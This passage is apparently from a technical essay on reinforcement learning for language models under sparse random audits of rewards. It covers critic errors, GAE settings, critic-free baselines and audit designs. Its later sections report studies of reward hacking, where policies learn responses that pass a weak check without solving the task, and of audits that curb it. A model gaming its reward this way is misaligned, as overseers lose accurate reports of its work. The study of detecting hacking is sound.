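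The policy trained with GenAC averaged 51.90% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.39% for VC-PPO, a version of PPO that pretrains an ordinary critic. This is a modest gain for a clearly better critic, and each GenAC training iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. Limited computation also can't fully explain poor critics, since SP³O and TPPO both improved critics that predict in a single pass.

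### Sampled values in place of a network

A trainer can also use Monte Carlo values in training, not just to test a critic. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses them in place of a critic. It samples $K$ continuations from the start of each reasoning step, averages their rewards, and uses the change in this average from one step to the next as the advantage. The continuations are used only to estimate values, not as training samples for the policy. The resulting policy gradient is unbiased for any $K \ge 1$.

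Kazemnejad and colleagues found that ordinary critics were hardly better than chance at comparing alternative steps. On two sets of mathematics problems, VinePPO outperformed PPO and reached the other methods' best results in as little as a third of the time, despite the extra sampling. The researchers also found that most steps barely change the chance of success, which helps explain why methods that give every token the same credit can do well.

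With random audits, VinePPO's gradient would remain unbiased but become very noisy. At 25 continuations per step, weighted rewards give each value estimate a standard deviation of 1.4, although the true value lies between 0 and 1. Auditing every continuation would reduce this to 0.1, but a ten-step solution would then take 250 audits, which is the running example's budget for 25,000 responses. VinePPO is practical only with a checker that can score every continuation, and the value estimates would include that checker's mistakes.

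### Changing the loss, the weights or the range

*Start Classifying* (2026) tests the histogram loss HL-Gauss in a PPO critic for language models. The critic assigns probabilities to 101 bins, and only the mean of this distribution enters the policy update. On five mathematics benchmarks with a 7B model, average accuracy was 18.74% with HL-Gauss and 15.88% with squared error. A critic with two bins, for success and failure, reached 15.50%, so classification alone doesn't explain the gain. Two-hot targets reached 17.55%, although they had done worse than squared error on Atari games.

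The paper also reports better calibration, particularly for partial responses that are likely to fail, where the squared-error critic was overconfident. With plain audited rewards, the bins only need to cover 0 to 1. If the same 101 bins had to cover weighted rewards up to 100, each would be about as wide as the whole range of true values.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, found that prompts with noisy returns can dominate the critic's updates, a problem closer to that of rare large targets. They therefore divide each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its sampled returns. This wouldn't work directly with weighted rewards, because with eight responses per prompt and a success rate of 0.5, about 96% of prompts would have eight returns of zero, and the trainer would be dividing by zero. It would have to calculate the noise from the audit probability and an estimated success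 rate instead.

Zhou and colleagues also warn against leaving out responses that hit the length limit when training both the policy and the critic. Without them, the policy learns to maximise its success rate among completed responses, and more of its responses can run over the limit. So auditors shouldn't skip unfinished responses, and the critic should train on them too.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) is more favorable to critics in general. Its method combines several changes, including training the critic on targets without bootstrapping and limiting its predictions to the known range of rewards. With one response per prompt, the method matched or exceeded methods that compare a group of responses. Some versions also give the critic a reference solution that the policy can't see, which helped on some tasks but led to overfitting on small datasets. Under random audits, the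 critic's predictions should be limited to the range of the unweighted rewards, even if the trainer uses weighted targets.

### Measuring the effect of rare audits

Before training the policy, Li and colleagues trained their critics on 20 batches of 512 responses, or 10,240 rewards. The critics still produced flat predictions, even with this warm-up and a reward for every response afterwards. At an audit probability of 0.01, collecting 10,240 rewards would take about a million responses.

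A trainer could measure the effect of rare audits without paying for any by simulating them on a task with a reliable automatic checker, such as arithmetic. The training code would reveal each reward to the critic with probability 0.01 and hide the rest. The checker could still score as many continuations as the Monte Carlo values require. Comparing this critic with a second one, trained on the same responses with every reward visible, would show how much of the error comes from rare audits.

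## How critic errors reach the policy update

Critics for language models often predict nearly the same value throughout a response, and sometimes predict a change in the wrong direction, even when every response has a reward. How much harm these errors do depends on where the prediction enters the advantage. An error in the baseline only adds variance, but an error in a bootstrapped prediction can make the policy favor the worse of two actions, and collecting more samples doesn't correct this.

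### The expected advantage with an imperfect critic

Write the critic's prediction as $V_\phi(s) = V^\pi(s) + e(s)$, so that $e(s)$ is its error at state $s$. The reward arrives after the last token, $T$, there is no discounting, and the critic hasn't trained on the episode in question. Each one-step residual then splits into the part that an exact critic would give and a part that comes from the errors:

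$$\delta_k = \big[r_k + V^\pi(s_{k+1}) - V^\pi(s_k)\big] + \big[e(s_{k+1}) - e(s_k)\big]$$

GAE adds up the residuals from token $t$ onwards with the weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2$ and so on. Averaged over the possible continuations, the exact part equals the true advantage at token $t$ and zero at every later token, because a true state value is already the average of the values that can follow it. Only the errors remain. The error at the current state appears once, with a weight of $-1$. The error $l$ states later appears twice, with a weight of $\lambda^{l-1}$ in the residual that leads to that state and $-\lambda^l$ in the residual that leaves it. The sum is

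$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_t \mid s_t, a_t\big] = A^\pi(s_t,a_t) - e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+l}) \mid s_t, a_t\big].$$

Random audits don't change this formula, since the weighted reward has the right mean.

The term $-e(s_t)$ is the same for every action, so it drops out of the expected gradient like any other baseline. The errors at later states can bias the gradient because the action influences which states come later. They cause no bias if $\lambda = 1$, where their weight is zero, or if they are equally large after every action.

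If the error keeps the same value $e$ over $n$ later states and then disappears, the sum is $(1-\lambda^n)\,e$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the sum is 5% of $e$ for one state, about half of $e$ for 14 states and nearly all of it for 100. Errors that persist are therefore much more harmful than errors that vanish after a token or two.

### A flat critic

Suppose the critic predicts the same number $c$ everywhere. Every residual before the end is then zero, and the last one is the reward minus $c$. A token $k$ steps before the last one receives

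$$\lambda^k\,(\tilde r - c).$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$, this signal halves about every 14 tokens. If $c = 0$, which is close to what a critic learns from a Huber loss, an audited correct answer gives its last token an advantage of 100. A token 200 steps earlier gets $100 \times 0.95^{200} \approx 0.0035$. In a long solution, the decisive step may come thousands of tokens before the end, so the reward has practically no effect on it.

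Because responses differ in length, a flat critic creates false preferences between equally good continuations. If all responses had the same length, it would weaken the updates to early tokens without reversing them. Suppose two continuations each succeed half of the time, but one ends after 20 more steps and the other after 40. With $c = 0$, their average advantages are 0.18 and 0.06, so the policy learns to prefer the shorter one. With $c = 0.9$, the averages are $-0.14$ and $-0.05$, so it learns to prefer the longer one.

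The error formula gives the same result for any critic that underestimates unfinished responses. A token that ends the response has no later states, so bootstrapped errors don't lower its estimated advantage. If the critic underestimates every unfinished response by 0.3, continuing for 100 tokens lowers an action's estimated advantage by 0.298 compared with stopping. The policy therefore learns to stop early even where continuing would raise the chance of success by 0.2.

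### A critic that has learned the proxy

If a trainer fits the critic to the plentiful proxy scores and uses audits only for the policy's reward, the critic learns the proxy's errors. Suppose that partway through a solution the policy chooses between action A, an honest approach that succeeds 80% of the time, and action B, a trick that succeeds 40% of the time. The proxy accepts 50% of the answers that follow A and 90% of those that follow B. A critic that fits the proxy perfectly predicts 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, so its errors relative to the true success rates are $-0.3$ and $0.5$.

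If these errors persist over $n$ later states, GAE's average advantage for A minus its average advantage for B is

$$0.4\,\lambda^n - 0.4\,(1-\lambda^n).$$

This is a weighted average of the true difference, 0.4, and the difference that the critic predicts, $-0.4$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the average is still slightly positive when $n = 13$, but it falls to $-0.01$ at $n = 14$ and to $-0.395$ at $n = 100$, which is nearly the critic's prediction. More samples reduce the estimate's variance but not its bias.

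At $\lambda = 1$, the average difference is the correct 0.4, but the audit noise is large. With weighted rewards, the trainer needs about 2,980 samples of each action, about 30 of them audited, before the difference is twice its standard error.

This kind of bias matters in practice when the critic's errors form a pattern. Random errors of the same size do far less harm. If the critic overrates one approach on this problem and underrates a similar one on the next, most of the false preferences cancel over a large batch, much like noise. A proxy's errors are rarely that random. If the proxy overrates a trick on thousands of prompts, the critic overrates it on all of them, and every batch pushes the policy in the same direction. The audits still penalise the trick, but the factor $\lambda^n$ may have removed the penalty by the time it reaches the token where the trick began.

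A calibration test on audited rewards would reveal the problem, since only 40% of the answers for which the critic predicts 0.9 would be correct. A test against proxy scores would not reveal it.

### What an accurate critic can do

The best argument for accepting the risk of bias is that bootstrapping can keep the noise from random auditing out of most of a response's advantage estimates. Schulman and colleagues explain the idea through *reward shaping*, which adds to each step's reward the change in some function of the state. Without discounting, these changes add up to a quantity that the action can't influence, so shaping leaves all advantages unchanged. GAE's residuals are rewards shaped by the critic's predictions. If the predictions are exact, an action's whole expected effect appears in its own residual and later residuals add only noise, so a smaller $\lambda$ discards only noise.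 If the predictions are inexact, later residuals also contain the evidence that corrects the critic's mistakes, and a smaller $\lambda$ discards that evidence along with the noise.

The following table shows both effects for a token 200 steps before the end, at a success rate of 0.5. The last column assumes the proxy-trained critic described above, with errors that persist over all 200 later states.

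| $\lambda$ | Weight of the reward | Audit noise, standard deviation | Average advantage of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | −0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.94 | −0.29 |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 5.8 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.0 | 0.40 |

A baseline gives a much smaller reduction than the one in the third column. Even a perfect baseline, subtracted before weighting, only lowers the standard deviation of the multiplier from about 7 to 5. Bootstrapping from an accurate critic makes the audit noise negligible at early tokens, although the last few dozen tokens still receive most of it. It also lets the policy learn from the 99% of responses that aren't audited, because the critic applies what it learned from earlier audits to each of them.

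An imperfect critic could still be worth using. Suppose its errors distort the comparison between two actions by 0.1. With weighted rewards and $\lambda = 1$, the trainer would need about 9,950 samples of each action to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.1. A small bias is preferable to that much noise for a choice that training rarely repeats, but if a behavior appears in every batch, the noise eventually averages out while the bias remains.

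The critic is the weak point of this case. Ordinary language-model critics predict the direction of a value change correctly only about half of the time, and at $\lambda = 0$ the advantage of every token but the last is just such a predicted change. In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues trained policies with $\lambda$ at 1, 0.95 and 0 for the policy update, using segments of a response instead of single tokens at $\lambda = 0$. Their log-odds critic led to better policies than an ordinary critic at all three settings. There is little other evidence. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed reinforcement learning for language models and found that nearly all methods use full returns, while bootstrapping remains largely unexplored.

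### An unbiased way to use the critic's last prediction

A trainer can remove some of the audit noise without lowering $\lambda$. In the usual code, the last residual of an episode is $I r/p - V_\phi(s_T)$, which subtracts the critic's prediction after weighting. The trainer can subtract it before weighting instead:

$$\frac{I}{p}\big(r - V_\phi(s_T)\big)$$

As with any baseline, this changes only the variance. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage becomes

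$$\hat A_t = V_\phi(s_T) - V_\phi(s_t) + \frac{I}{p}\big(r - V_\phi(s_T)\big).$$

This is the corrected proxy formula with the critic's last prediction as the proxy. Its average is $r - V_\phi(s_t)$ no matter how wrong the critic is, so the policy gradient stays unbiased. An unaudited response gets the change in the critic's prediction from the current token to the end, and an audited response also gets a correction.

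As with a proxy, the audit noise depends on the mean squared error of the prediction. If the critic recognises correct answers well enough to reduce that error to 0.05, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.2 at every token, compared with about 7 in the usual code.

This use suits a critic that performs poorly in the middle of a response. In Wang and colleagues' *SPPO* experiments, an ordinary critic separated correct from incorrect answers only near the end, so its last predictions might be good even though its bootstrapped values would be poor. However, that critic learned from a reward for every response, and one that learns from rare audits may be worse at recognising correct answers. If a new trick fools the critic, the audit noise increases, as it would with a faulty proxy, but this introduces no bias.

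The approach applies the doubly robust formula, and the argument for it is algebraic. None of the language-model experiments discussed here tested it under random audits.

### Separate settings for the critic and the policy

GAE's $\lambda$ often appears twice in training code. It sets the advantages for the policy update and also the critic's own targets, because a common target is the critic's old prediction plus the estimated advantage:

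$$V_\phi(s_t) + \hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}V_\phi(s_{t+l}) + \lambda^{T-t}\tilde r$$

For an early token and $\lambda = 0.95$, this target consists almost entirely of the critic's predictions for the next few dozen tokens. The reward can influence early states only by propagating backwards over many updates. At $\lambda = 1$, the target is the return itself. Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target on simulated robots and noticed no difference in performance, but the robots earned a reward at every timestep.

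Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write long solutions to competition mathematics problems. They followed common practice by setting $\lambda = 0.95$ and starting the critic from a reward model, a network trained to score finished responses. The policy's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

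They found that the critic gave low values to early tokens, because a reward model rates unfinished text poorly. Its predictions rose as a response progressed, which gave early tokens positive advantages. They conclude that this made the model favour early tokens and therefore shorter responses. The error formula suggests a more specific cause. Adding the same positive amount to every action's advantage doesn't change the expected gradient, but a critic that underrates unfinished text gives an advantage to any token that ends the response or brings the end closer.

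VC-PPO makes two changes. Before training the policy, it generates responses from the frozen policy and fits the critic to their full returns. During policy training, it uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets but keeps a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes five further changes to PPO, including a $\lambda$ for the policy that depends on response length. The table gives percent accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The two columns come from different setups and aren't comparable.

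| Method | VC-PPO experiments | VAPO experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Without critic pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Without separate $\lambda$ settings | 29.4 | 33 |
| With a fixed $\lambda$ for the policy | (same as full method) | 45 |
| Critic-free comparison | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |

Pretraining made the largest difference. Without it, the VAPO run collapsed the same way ordinary PPO did. This fits the error formula, since a critic with large errors in a consistent direction does the most harm when the policy bootstraps from it.

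The VC-PPO experiments also varied $\lambda$ for the policy while keeping $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets. Accuracy was 34.3% at a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a critic tolerates noisy targets better than a policy tolerates noisy advantages, which would favour some bootstrapping in the policy update. The version without separate settings scored almost the same as the version with a policy $\lambda$ of 1, with identical figures on two of the three benchmarks. The two may be the same run, in which case the comparison shows the effect of the policy's $\lambda$ but does not measure the effect of the critic's.

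The results also don't show that bootstrapping gave better credit to early steps. Even at $\lambda = 0.99$, the reward's weight falls below one in a billion about 2,100 tokens before the end. If the critic's predictions were fairly flat over the early tokens, those tokens received almost no update, and the gain came from training mainly on the last few hundred tokens with less noise. If the critic tracked changes in value well, the early tokens received useful updates. Accuracy scores can't show which explanation is right, but Monte Carlo value estimates could.

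Errors in the critic's predictions for later states can bias the policy gradient, because those predictions remain in the bootstrapped returns. Yuan and colleagues also argue that GAE with any value function adds no bias, but their derivation removes only the baseline at the current state.

### A λ that depends on length

VAPO sets the policy's $\lambda$ for a response of $l$ tokens to

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

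This gives a $\lambda$ of 0.95 for 400 tokens and 0.9975 for 8,000. $\lambda$ increases with length because a fixed value of 0.95 leaves almost nothing of the reward 100 tokens before the end ($0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006).

The rule makes the reward reach the same fraction of every response, but that fraction is small. The reward's weight is about $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, at a token 5% of the way back from the end, and $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005, at the midpoint. In an 8,000-token response, the reward reaches the last few hundred tokens, compared with the last few dozen when $\lambda = 0.95$. Early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic. In a 100-token response, the rule lowers $\lambda$ to 0.8, so less of the reward reaches the first tokens than with 0.95.

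The 15-point gain from the rule may therefore come from spreading the reward over more of the conclusion rather than from removing bootstrapping. *TPPO* separately compared VAPO with ordinary PPO and found no clear benefit from the method as a whole. VAPO averaged 32.0% on mathematics with a 4B model and 37.6% with an 8B model, while PPO averaged 34.6% and 37.5%. That version of PPO used $\lambda = 1$, so it never had the problem that VAPO's $\lambda$ settings are meant to solve. Much of the gain reported in *VAPO* could come from its weak starting point, PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ and a critic initialised from a reward model.

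Every response in these experiments had a reward, so the best $\lambda$ could be different under random audits. More noise favours a smaller $\lambda$, but a critic trained on fewer rewards has larger errors, which favour a larger one. Pretraining the critic would also take more responses to collect the same number of rewards. VAPO pretrained its critic for 50 steps, and its later batches held 8,192 responses. If the pretraining batches were equally large, the critic was trained on about 410,000 rewards before the first policy update. With an audit probability of 0.01, the same responses would supply about 4,100 rewards.

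Pretraining the critic for longer on so few rewards might not help. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues' policies reached an accuracy of 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that the critic overfitted in the 150-step run. A critic with a hundredth of the rewards would probably overfit sooner.

### A critic that has already seen the episode

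Even with $\lambda = 1$, the critic can bias the gradient if it has already trained on the episode it scores, because its prediction then depends partly on that episode's outcome.

Suppose training has moved the prediction a fraction $h$ of the way from its old value, $V_{\text{old}}$, to the episode's return, $G$. The return minus the new prediction is

$$G - \big[V_{\text{old}} + h\,(G - V_{\text{old}})\big] = (1-h)\,(G - V_{\text{old}}).$$

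If $h$ had the same value below 1 for every episode, training would only slow down. But a network fits some episodes more closely than others, so the episodes it has memorised contribute less to the policy update.

With weighted rewards, the episodes most at risk are the audited correct ones, because they have by far the largest errors. Suppose the critic has moved halfway from 0.5 to 100 on these episodes and stayed at 0.5 on all others. An audited correct answer then gets a multiplier of 49.75 instead of 99.5. Averaged over audited and unaudited cases, the multiplier for a correct answer is 0.0025 instead of 0.5, while for a wrong answer it is still $-0.5$. The difference between the two, which the policy learns from, has fallen by about half.

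The published VC-PPO algorithm avoids this by calculating all advantages before it updates either network on the batch. A trainer who keeps audited episodes for later policy updates needs cross-fitting instead.

Reusing a batch for several policy steps causes a related problem, even with a perfect critic. PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy by comparing each token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated the response. In the usual setting, it stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by more than 20% and stops discouraging a token once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

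If the trainer subtracts the baseline after weighting, audited correct answers get a push of 99.5 and can reach the upper limit quickly, while unaudited answers get a push of only $-0.5$ and rarely reach the lower limit. The limits therefore remove much of the reinforcement but little of the discouragement, and the average push is right only if both apply in full. If the limits remove half of the large pushes, the push for a correct answer again averages 0.0025 instead of 0.5. Subtracting the baseline before weighting is safer here because audited correct and wrong answers get pushes of 50 and $-50$, and unaudited answers get none.

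### Correct on average, but on a different path

Bias concerns the average update from a fixed policy. Training with unbiased updates can still end with a poor policy, because each update changes the policy that generates the next batch, so chance results early in training affect which actions the policy tries later. The baseline influences this process in a way that its effect on variance doesn't capture.

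In a small example, a policy chooses between the approaches A and B from above, which succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The trainer uses the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. For this policy, each step changes the log-odds of choosing A by the step size times the multiplier, divided by the probability of the chosen approach. If the policy chose B, the sign of the change is reversed.

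With a step size of 0.01, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.004 per response, whatever the baseline. But if the baseline is 0, only audited correct answers change the policy. The first of these has a one-in-three chance of coming from B. If it does, the log-odds fall by 2, and the probability of choosing A drops from 0.5 to 0.12. The next audited correct answer then has a 79% chance of coming from B, and if it does, A's probability falls to 0.04. The average stays correct only because the policy would make a very large jump back if A were chosen, audited and correct.

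With a baseline of 0, only an audited success of A can restore A's probability. Subtracting a positive baseline after weighting also makes each unaudited answer slightly less likely. While the policy mostly chooses B, these updates mostly lower B's probability, so the policy still sometimes chooses A. The error $e(s_t)$ can therefore affect how quickly the policy commits to its early successes, even though it doesn't change the expected update. If the critic predicts almost 0 everywhere, the policy risks committing too early.

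*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies this effect in simple choice problems and problems with several states. It shows that two baselines can give the gradient the same variance and still lead to different learning paths. With the natural policy gradient, training with the baseline that minimises variance can end at a suboptimal policy, while some larger baselines guarantee convergence to the optimal policy.

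*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows, more reassuringly for critics, that the natural policy gradient converges to the best policy if the baseline is the true state value. The reason is again that this baseline makes the policy commit less strongly to the actions it happens to sample, which may matter more than lower variance. The two results don't conflict, because the minimum-variance baseline and the state value generally differ. Neither result shows how large the effect is for a language model trained with PPO, whose limits on each update would rule out jumps as large as those in the example.

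The *SPPO* experiments show why it helps to distinguish biased updates from bad paths. Ordinary PPO lowered a 1.5B model's average accuracy from 44.96% to 44.06% but raised a 7B model's by about four points. Wang and colleagues attribute PPO's instability partly to bias in GAE over long responses, but they ran PPO with $\lambda = 1$, where a critic's errors don't bias the gradient. The smaller model's poor result therefore needs another explanation, such as noisy updates, steps that were too large or PPO's limits on each update.

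When training goes wrong, a trainer can look for the cause by freezing the policy and averaging the update over more and more fresh responses, once with the usual $\lambda$ and once with $\lambda = 1$. If the two averages converge to different directions, the critic's errors are biasing the update, and the trainer needs a larger $\lambda$ or a better critic. If they agree, smaller steps or larger batches are more likely to help. Under random audits, this comparison needs many audited responses, so it is easier to run on a task with a reliable automatic checker.

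## Training without a critic

A *critic-free method* computes its baseline from the rewards of other sampled responses, so it has no critic network whose errors could bias the policy gradient. According to Yang and colleagues, such methods dominate reinforcement learning for language models, though some researchers argue that critics help on long tasks. Under random audits, however, nearly all of the other responses' rewards are zero, so averaging a few of them gives a poor baseline.

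### Baselines from other rewards

The simplest choice is the average reward of the whole batch. It works with one response per prompt but ignores that some prompts are harder than others. *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out* (RLOO) samples a group of $K$ responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other $K-1$ as the baseline for each response:

$$\hat A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

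*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group, which includes the response's own reward.

RLOO leaves the gradient exactly unbiased. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a short proof, which relies on the policy drawing the responses independently. For any other response $j$ in the group,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[r_j]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

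The proof doesn't cover GRPO's average, because that average includes the response's own reward with weight $1/K$. But Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that the GRPO advantage without further normalisation is always $(K-1)/K$ times the RLOO advantage. The expected gradient therefore keeps its direction and only shrinks by that factor, which is 0.94 for a group of 16. A slightly larger step size compensates if every prompt has the same number of responses. If some prompts had only two, their gradients would be halved and they would have too little influence on the update.

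The same reasoning applies to a batch average. With 256 responses, including a response's own reward in the average scales the gradient by 255/256, and leaving it out makes the gradient unbiased.

Weighted rewards don't change any of this, since each one still averages to the true reward. The original GRPO also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which is a separate source of bias. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) explains that this bias arises because the divisor depends on every reward in the group.

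### A group of 16 under random audits

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt in the running example, and the trainer audits each with probability 0.01. About 85% of such groups contain no audited answers ($0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$). Their rewards are all zero, so their advantages are all zero and the group has no effect on the policy. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts with identical rewards *zero-variance prompts*. If the trainer audited every answer, only about one group in 33,000 would have identical rewards.

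An audited wrong answer also gets a reward of zero. In total, 92% of groups contain no audited correct answer and contribute nothing.

If an audit finds one correct answer, that answer gets a reward of 100. Its RLOO advantage is 100, and each of the other 15 answers gets $-100/15 = -6.67$, even though about half of them are also correct. The update is right only on average, over many groups in which different correct answers are audited.

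The next table gives the second moment of the multiplier for different baselines when each is subtracted after weighting and every prompt has a success rate of 0.5.

| Rewards | No baseline | Exact state value | RLOO, group of 16 | Leave-one-out average, batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer audited | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Corrected proxy, 5% errors | 5.45 | 5.20 | 5.55 | 5.22 |
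| Weighted rewards | 50.0 | 49.75 | 53.1 | 49.9 |

With full audits, a group of 16 is nearly as good as an exact critic. With weighted rewards, it is worse than no baseline at all. The average of 15 weighted rewards has a variance of $49.75/15 = 3.3$, which the baseline adds to the multiplier, while even an exact baseline removes only 0.25. Comparing the two quantities shows that RLOO lowers the second moment only if

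$$K > \frac{1}{pv},$$

which is 200 answers per prompt at a success rate of 0.5 and 2,000 at 0.05.

The batch average is better here because it uses 255 other rewards. It ignores differences between prompts, but if success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, this would add only 0.083 to the second moment. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that small groups give noisy estimates of the state value. Rare audits make this problem much worse.

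Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on group size outside language models. In *Group Policy Gradient*, they replaced PPO's critic with the average return at the same timestep across a group of parallel simulations. After 200 updates on a simulated running robot, PPO scored higher with four simulations (1,346 points against 1,032), but the group average scored higher with 128 (2,774 against 1,517). When each answer is audited with probability $p = 0.01$, a group of 16 answers contains 0.16 audits on average, so it is more like their smallest groups than their largest.

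A critic-free trainer can do better by averaging the plain rewards of recent audits and subtracting this average before weighting. If the audits come from earlier batches, the average doesn't depend on the current answers, so the gradient stays exactly unbiased. With the last 100 audits, the average has a standard error of 0.05 and the second moment is 25.25, compared with 25 for an exact baseline. Averaging within a group is rarely possible, because 86% of audited answers have no other audited answer in their group. The running average gives every prompt the same baseline, even if their success rates differ. If those rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, an exact critic would lower the second moment to 16.7.

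### How many audits a comparison takes

No baseline adds information about which answers are correct. Suppose the policy can solve a kind of problem in two ways, one with a success rate of 0.5 and the other with 0.6. With $n$ audits of each, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4}{n}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt n}.$$

The true difference of 0.1 reaches twice this standard error at $n = 196$. Telling the two approaches apart therefore takes about 200 audits of each, or roughly 20,000 episodes each at an audit probability of 0.01. Comparing averages of weighted rewards instead would take about 44,000 episodes of each. If both approaches are equally common, collecting 20,000 episodes of each takes more than 150 batches of 256 episodes, and the policy will have changed a lot by then.

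An accurate proxy lowers these numbers. If the proxy is wrong on 5% of answers from either approach, the corrected proxy reward needs about 4,200 episodes of each approach, with 42 audits.

A critic also needs audited rewards, but it can apply what it learns from them to later responses. A critic-free method retains what it learns from an audit only through the change to the policy.

### Auditing whole groups

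The trainer can also select groups at random and audit every answer in them. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026) studied this option for coding agents in the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*. According to Li and colleagues in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, the post measures the variance of several audit estimators on a fixed set of attempts, without training a model. It compares audits of whole groups with audits of single attempts, and corrections to rewards with corrections to advantages.

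The correction to the advantages has the same form as the corrected proxy reward. Let $A_i^w$ be the advantage that response $i$ gets from proxy rewards, and $A_i^F$ the one it would get if the trainer audited its whole group. With $Z = 1$ for an audited group, $Z = 0$ otherwise, and $q$ for the probability of an audit,

$$\hat A_i = A_i^w + \frac{Z}{q}\big(A_i^F - A_i^w\big).$$

This averages to $A_i^F$ regardless of how the trainer computes advantages within a group, and its variance is $\frac{1-q}{q}(A_i^F - A_i^w)^2$. Audits therefore reduce variance most in groups where they would change the advantages most. Sakib and colleagues favour groups where more attempts pass the proxy.

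The running example has no proxy, so $A_i^w = 0$. Auditing one group in a hundred requires as many audits on average as auditing one answer in a hundred, but it lets the trainer compare 16 plain rewards with each other. The second moment of the multiplier falls from 53.1 to 26.7.

However, the 16 multipliers in a group are now either all zero or all large. In the one-parameter toy policy, where every answer changes the same parameter, this raises the variance of a group's average gradient from 0.83 to 6.24. In a large model, different answers may mostly change different parameters, and the smaller multipliers would then be an advantage. A trainer can check which case applies by computing both kinds of update on a task with a reliable automatic checker.

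### Audit designs in training

Li and colleagues tested several audit designs in training, all of which audited only responses that had passed the weak check. A *hack* is a response that passes this check without solving the task. In Countdown-Code, their arithmetic environment, a response received a reward of 1.2 for passing and 0.2 for a well-formed failure. Each run lasted 40 steps and began from a model that already produced hacks in about a quarter of its responses. The basic audit budget was 28% of passing responses.

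The main designs gave a caught hack a reward of $-0.8$, which is 1 below the failure reward of 0.2, just as the pass reward is 1 above it. In a group with four hacks and four failures, each hack has an advantage of 0.5 without an audit, and each failure has $-0.5$. If a caught hack received 0.2, a full audit would make all rewards equal and the policy would learn nothing from the group. At $-0.8$, a full audit reverses the signs of the advantages, so the policy learns to avoid the hack.

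The designs differed in which responses they audited and whether they divided the correction by the audit probability:

- *Targeted audits* covered whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest responses passed, until the budget ran out. Caught hacks received $-0.8$, with no weighting.
- *Weighted audits* covered single responses at random and divided the correction by 0.28.
- *The group-level correction* was the formula of Sakib and colleagues, with every group equally likely to be audited.
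- *A full audit* covered every passing response.

Targeting works because a hack gains most when few others in its group pass. If only one response in a group of 16 passes, its reward exceeds the group average by 94% of the gap between passing and failing. If 15 pass, each passing reward exceeds the average by only 6% of that gap.

The table shows the Countdown-Code results. Late hacking is the share of hacks over the last ten steps. The accuracy column gives each run's difference from targeted audits in accuracy on held-out problems, in percentage points.

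| Audit design | Late hacking | Difference in accuracy | Audits in first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | below 1% | – | 1,403 |
| Weighted, single responses | below 1% | −6.1, −11.8, −7.3 | 1,341 |
| Group-level correction | 0.35–2.19% | −8.0, −11.5, −10.0 | 1,429 |
| Group-level correction, reallocated | 0.27% | −1.2 | 1,498 |
| Full audit | 0.12% in first run | +2.1, 0.0, −2.2 | 5,089 |
| Random groups, unweighted | 50.12% | −5.3 | 2,368 |

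The last row uses neither weighting nor targeting. At an audit rate of 0.28, a hack earned an average reward of $0.72 \times 1.2 - 0.28 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, still more than the 0.2 for an honest failure. Dividing the correction by the audit probability lowers the hack's average to $-0.8$, which explains why both unbiased corrections reduced hacking.

In the other environment, which used programming problems and an audit budget of 33%, targeted audits almost eliminated hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. Unweighted audits of random groups left hacking at 36% to 52%, even with about twice as many audits. The group-level correction suppressed hacking in two of three runs and left it at 3.44% in the third. Held-out accuracy didn't differ detectably between the group-level correction and targeted audits, but accuracy in this environment hardly changed even when hacking was widespread,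 so the comparison had little chance of detecting a loss in accuracy.

### Noise and the choice of what to audit

The full audit suggests that noise and allocation caused the accuracy loss in Countdown-Code. For a given batch, it applies exactly the update that the group-level correction gives on average, yet the full audit's accuracy stayed close to that of targeted audits.

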